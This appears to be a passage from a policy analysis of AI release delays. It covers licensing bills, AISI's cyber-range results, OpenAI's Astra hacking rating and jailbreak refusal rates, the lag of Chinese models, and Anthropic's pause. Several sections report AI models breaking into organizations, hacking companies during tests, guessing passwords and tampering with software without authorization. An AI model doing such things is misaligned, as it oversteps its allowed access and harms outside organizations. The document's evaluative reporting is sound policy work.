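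The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. This is a good argument for SAFE's approach, since CAISI has already tested models and five resident teams would be a small operation by federal standards. However, the evaluators would work alongside the people they were judging, and some would hope to work for them later. The agency could rotate evaluators between companies and require a waiting period before they take a job at one, though a strict waiting period would also make them harder to recruit.

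A regulator would be easier to fund than to staff. Developers could pay review fees, as drug companies do, and the fees would be trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Relying on fees would give the regulator a reason to please developers, but if it depended on annual appropriations instead, it could lose its budget whenever a president disliked its work.

### Smaller developers

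Opponents of licensing often suspect that big developers support it because it would burden smaller competitors more. A large company can assign fifty people to an application and absorb a month's delay, which a startup with one product may not survive. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, critics of the June draft complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share. The draft also set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, which would hurt a startup far more than Google.

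The sponsors reply that small companies aren't covered. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as a risk-based framework. The bill's heaviest duties fall on companies that spend enormous sums on AI, and any company with the money to train a frontier model can afford an auditor.

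That works for a startup training a modest model of its own, but less well for one that downloads an open-weight frontier model and retrains it. FRONTIER counts the original training run together with later modifications, so the retrained model could be over the threshold even if the startup paid for only a small fraction of the computing. The spending tiers would probably spare the startup most of the duties. But a criminal can remove a model's safeguards for less than $50 million, so the exemption for small companies also leaves some dangerous models unreviewed.

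Liability is harder to limit by company size. Under SAFE, a developer would have to pay for unintended harm its model did to outsiders. Anthropic or Google could cover a large judgment, but a small developer would need insurance, and insurers have little experience to base a price on. Congress could cap damages for small companies, but then their victims would bear the rest of the loss.

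## Whether holding back a model is worth the cost

The bills in Congress all assume that keeping a dangerous model from the public, at least for a while, can prevent more harm than it causes. Peltzman tried to weigh the harm prevented against the harm caused for drugs, using years of data. AI models have been delayed only a few times, most of them for weeks, so the argument depends on tests of what models can do and on guesses about how people would use the extra time.

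### How dangerous the newest models are

Some of the best evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but on December 1 AISI reported that two had.

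Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate sections, for corporate work, management and research, as well as automated security software and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Its only instruction was to take control of the research section's Windows computers by getting the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

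Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had held back at the government's request in June, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than a security consultant would charge for a day.

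A mistake in the router's settings helped the models by letting them pose as machines inside the network, so the result doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI had also turned off OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

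OpenAI had already concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra was unusually dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. In tests with outside and in-house benchmarks and experts, Astra took over a computer through its browser as soon as the browser opened one file. It also combined several previously unknown flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

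The security company Irregular was a little less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Perhaps the two companies define "hardened" differently.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it announced the rating, because it judged the safeguards good enough. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused 59%. Other filters check what gets past those refusals, but an attacker can keep trying. The danger to the public therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards hold, which Zero Energy didn't measure.

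### What a delay can prevent

An essay in Common Dreams argues that legal controls have to apply before an AI model is released, because no fund could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers warn about. By contrast, insurers and compensation funds can pay the victims of an explosion at a chemical plant.

Some harm can't be undone, which weakens the reply that people can repair most of the damage from hacking and that a developer can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous. A company can restore its files from a backup, but that doesn't help patients who die while a hospital's computers are down. And once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

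But delay alone doesn't prevent irreversible harm. If a model is as dangerous in May as it was in March, waiting two months only postpones the danger. Either the model's safeguards or its potential victims' defenses have to improve in the meantime.

After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman, who usually favors speed, said developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

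It is less clear how much a few weeks' delay can improve software security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. But Anthropic has the models and the engineers, and it doesn't need permission to fix its own software. When a model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it. Astra found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine during one of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI was still reporting them to the maintainers when it published its results. A delay protects people only from the flaws that someone fixes before it ends, so discoveries alone, like the thousands that Mythos Preview made in the spring, are a poor measure of the delay's value.

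For now, developers mostly decide when a model is ready. Hatheway objects that the companies racing to ship products and satisfy investors are also judging whether those products are safe. Their spending adds to the pressure. According to the Common Dreams essay, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, so it would have to keep paying during a pause.

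OpenAI's conduct is some evidence on the other side, because it shows that companies can act against their short-term interest. OpenAI gave its own model the rating most likely to alarm regulators, stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But it also wrote the definition of "Critical", chose the tests and decided that its safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders have to trust its judgment at each step.

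### What people lose by waiting

In his June essay on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argued that a developer earns back a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release. Then competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the period when the model makes the most money.

Not all of this loss to the developer is a loss to society. If a customer buys from a competitor instead, the competitor gains the sale. And if officials delay every developer's models equally, each model can stay at the frontier for as long as before, because the models that would overtake it are also late. Ball's argument is strongest when the government delays one company or doesn't say when the delay will end. He also warned that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve the hundred or so companies that the government might allow to use a model. That is a good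 objection to restricting access permanently, but a 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's hardly changes what a data center will earn.

Ball also argues that developers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model. Nobody could have designed modern computer security when software was new, and he thinks AI safety is similar. OpenAI's plans for Astra offer some support for this. The company expected the model's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and intended to adjust them afterwards.

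But wide use reveals some mistakes better than others. A programmer will complain when the filter blocks a harmless request, but a criminal who finds a way past it will keep quiet. A developer could also learn a good deal by expanding a preview from twenty organizations to a few thousand, without offering the model to everyone at once.

Ball worries most that the few groups with early access will probably be ones that are already powerful, including the federal government, and that the public won't be able to see how they use the models. This matters more the longer the delay lasts. A bank that has a model for a month before its customers do can fix its software, but with a three-year lead it can also build products that smaller banks can't match. Officials could reduce the problem by giving early access to hospitals and to volunteers who maintain free software, but most people would still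 be left out.

R Street had a more practical objection to the June directive on Fable. It argued that export controls work when officials can count crates and inspect warehouses, but a hosted model has neither, and users can easily disguise where they are. That is a problem for a ban on foreign users, but a rule that kept a model from the whole public for a month wouldn't require officials to identify which users are foreign.

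R Street objects that the government was inconsistent because it left similar models alone, and that objection applies to delays more generally. If attackers can get the same help from another model, withholding Fable hurts its users without protecting anyone.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The other model could well be a Chinese one that anyone can download. In July, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best models from February, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model from November 2025.

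More recent estimates suggest that the gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap, estimated in September at three to six months, could grow to nine. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had made their models harder to distill. The same article cites a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for late 2026, though it could be off by two or three months.

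With a lead of that size, a 30-day review would still leave an American model about five months ahead of its Chinese competitors. If every model came out a month late, the lead would shrink by only one month in total, unless the developer also started training each successor later.

Some buyers will choose Chinese models anyway because they are cheap. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. A short delay has little effect on that comparison, but a sudden shutdown makes buyers doubt that an American model will remain available. AISI considers it an advantage of open-weight models that the supplier can't change or withdraw them. A review that applied only to new models would let customers keep the ones they were already using.

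The argument about China is also about national power. David Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei agrees that the lead limits how much American developers can slow down. But nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks many of them are reacting to Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips its developers lack. This is a convincing reply to objections to a six-week delay, but less so for a long pause, because a competitor would have time to get the chips.

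The lag also limits how long an American delay can protect anyone. If open-weight developers needed four to nine months to match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an equally capable model would become available to download between January and June 2027. AISI warned that its July figures might not predict how quickly open models would match the biggest recent jumps in ability.

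A joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July gives a reason for that caution. According to CAISI (2026), K3 completed an older, easier simulated attack in one of ten tries, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven. When the testers gave K3 a set of 41 known browser flaws to exploit, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the 41.

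### A worked example

A delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of serious harm, times the cost of that harm, is greater than the weekly benefit lost times the number of weeks.

Suppose a developer is considering an eight-week delay in releasing a model that is very good at hacking. The following numbers are assumptions. A serious attack would cost $50 billion. If the developer releases the model today, there is a 4% chance that someone will use it, or a similar model, for such an attack. Each week of delay costs the public $150 million in work the model would have done.

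Eight weeks of delay therefore cost $1.2 billion. To be worth that much, the delay has to reduce the chance of an attack by at least 2.4 percentage points, because 2.4% of $50 billion is $1.2 billion.

If the developer keeps the model to itself and spends the time improving its safeguards, the chance might fall from 4% to 3%. That prevents $500 million of expected harm, which is less than the delay costs. If the developer also lets defenders use the model to find and fix flaws, the chance might fall to 1%, preventing $1.5 billion of expected harm. The delay also costs less, because the defenders get some of the model's benefit, say $30 million a week. That leaves a loss of $120 million a week, or $960 million in total.

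Suppose that after four weeks a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers can use that model, so the developer's better safeguards no longer reduce the risk, and the developer might as well release its own. If defenders had no access during the four weeks, the delay cost $600 million and achieved nothing. If they had access and completed half of their repairs, the delay cost $480 million and lowered the chance by 1.5 points, which is worth $750 million.

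| Situation (all figures assumed) | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, model locked away | $500 million | $1,200 million | No |
| Eight weeks, defenders have access | $1,500 million | $960 million | Yes |
| Competitor after four weeks, model locked away | $0 | $600 million | No |
| Competitor after four weeks, defenders have access | $750 million | $480 million | Yes |

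In this example, the delay is worthwhile only with early access in both cases, but that result depends on the assumed cost of an attack. If an attack would cost less than $32 billion, the eight-week delay isn't worthwhile even with early access. If it would cost more than $120 billion, the delay is worthwhile even without early access, as long as no competitor appears. People who disagree about delays are often imagining attacks of very different sizes. According to the Common Dreams essay, Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. That figure is about AI as a whole, not a single release, but anyone who believes it will accept much longer delays than someone who expects more of the hacking that companies already deal with.

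### Harm before release

The example also leaves out harm that a model does before its release, which a review at release comes too late to prevent. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases besides the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in the test setup gave it internet access. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

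Government testers can have the same problem. AISI disclosed that during one of its tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. Such tests often run without a model's safeguards, so reviewing more models before release means taking this risk more often. The obvious precaution is to test without internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

OpenAI later built a test with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in its own simulations, AISI found that Astra tampered without authorization with software that other people rely on more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two results come from different tests and may both be right, but a developer that had run only the first would have been too confident.

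A check earlier than release would catch more of this. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before its own staff use it, according to the company's safety overview for Astra. A check at release can make one problem slightly worse, because the developer can keep using the model internally, including to build the next one, while the public waits.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Business Today, the pause covers some of its models and will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones.

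Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, rejects stopping AI development altogether in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he argues that the industry has to slow down.

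Investors didn't treat this as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. But Amodei said holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Tech Trenches is skeptical of the whole announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so its newest products were already on sale. Still, Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened. Anthropic had told investors about a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble.

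Amodei doesn't present the pause as a substitute for regulation. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The pause shows that a rich company near the front of the industry can hold a model back without a law requiring it, but it is weak evidence that a poorer company, or one falling behind, would do the same.

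It is also hard to tell how much the pause protects anyone. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market, so attackers lose little by waiting if the models Anthropic is withholding are no better at hacking. If those models are much better, the pause may be preventing serious harm, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.
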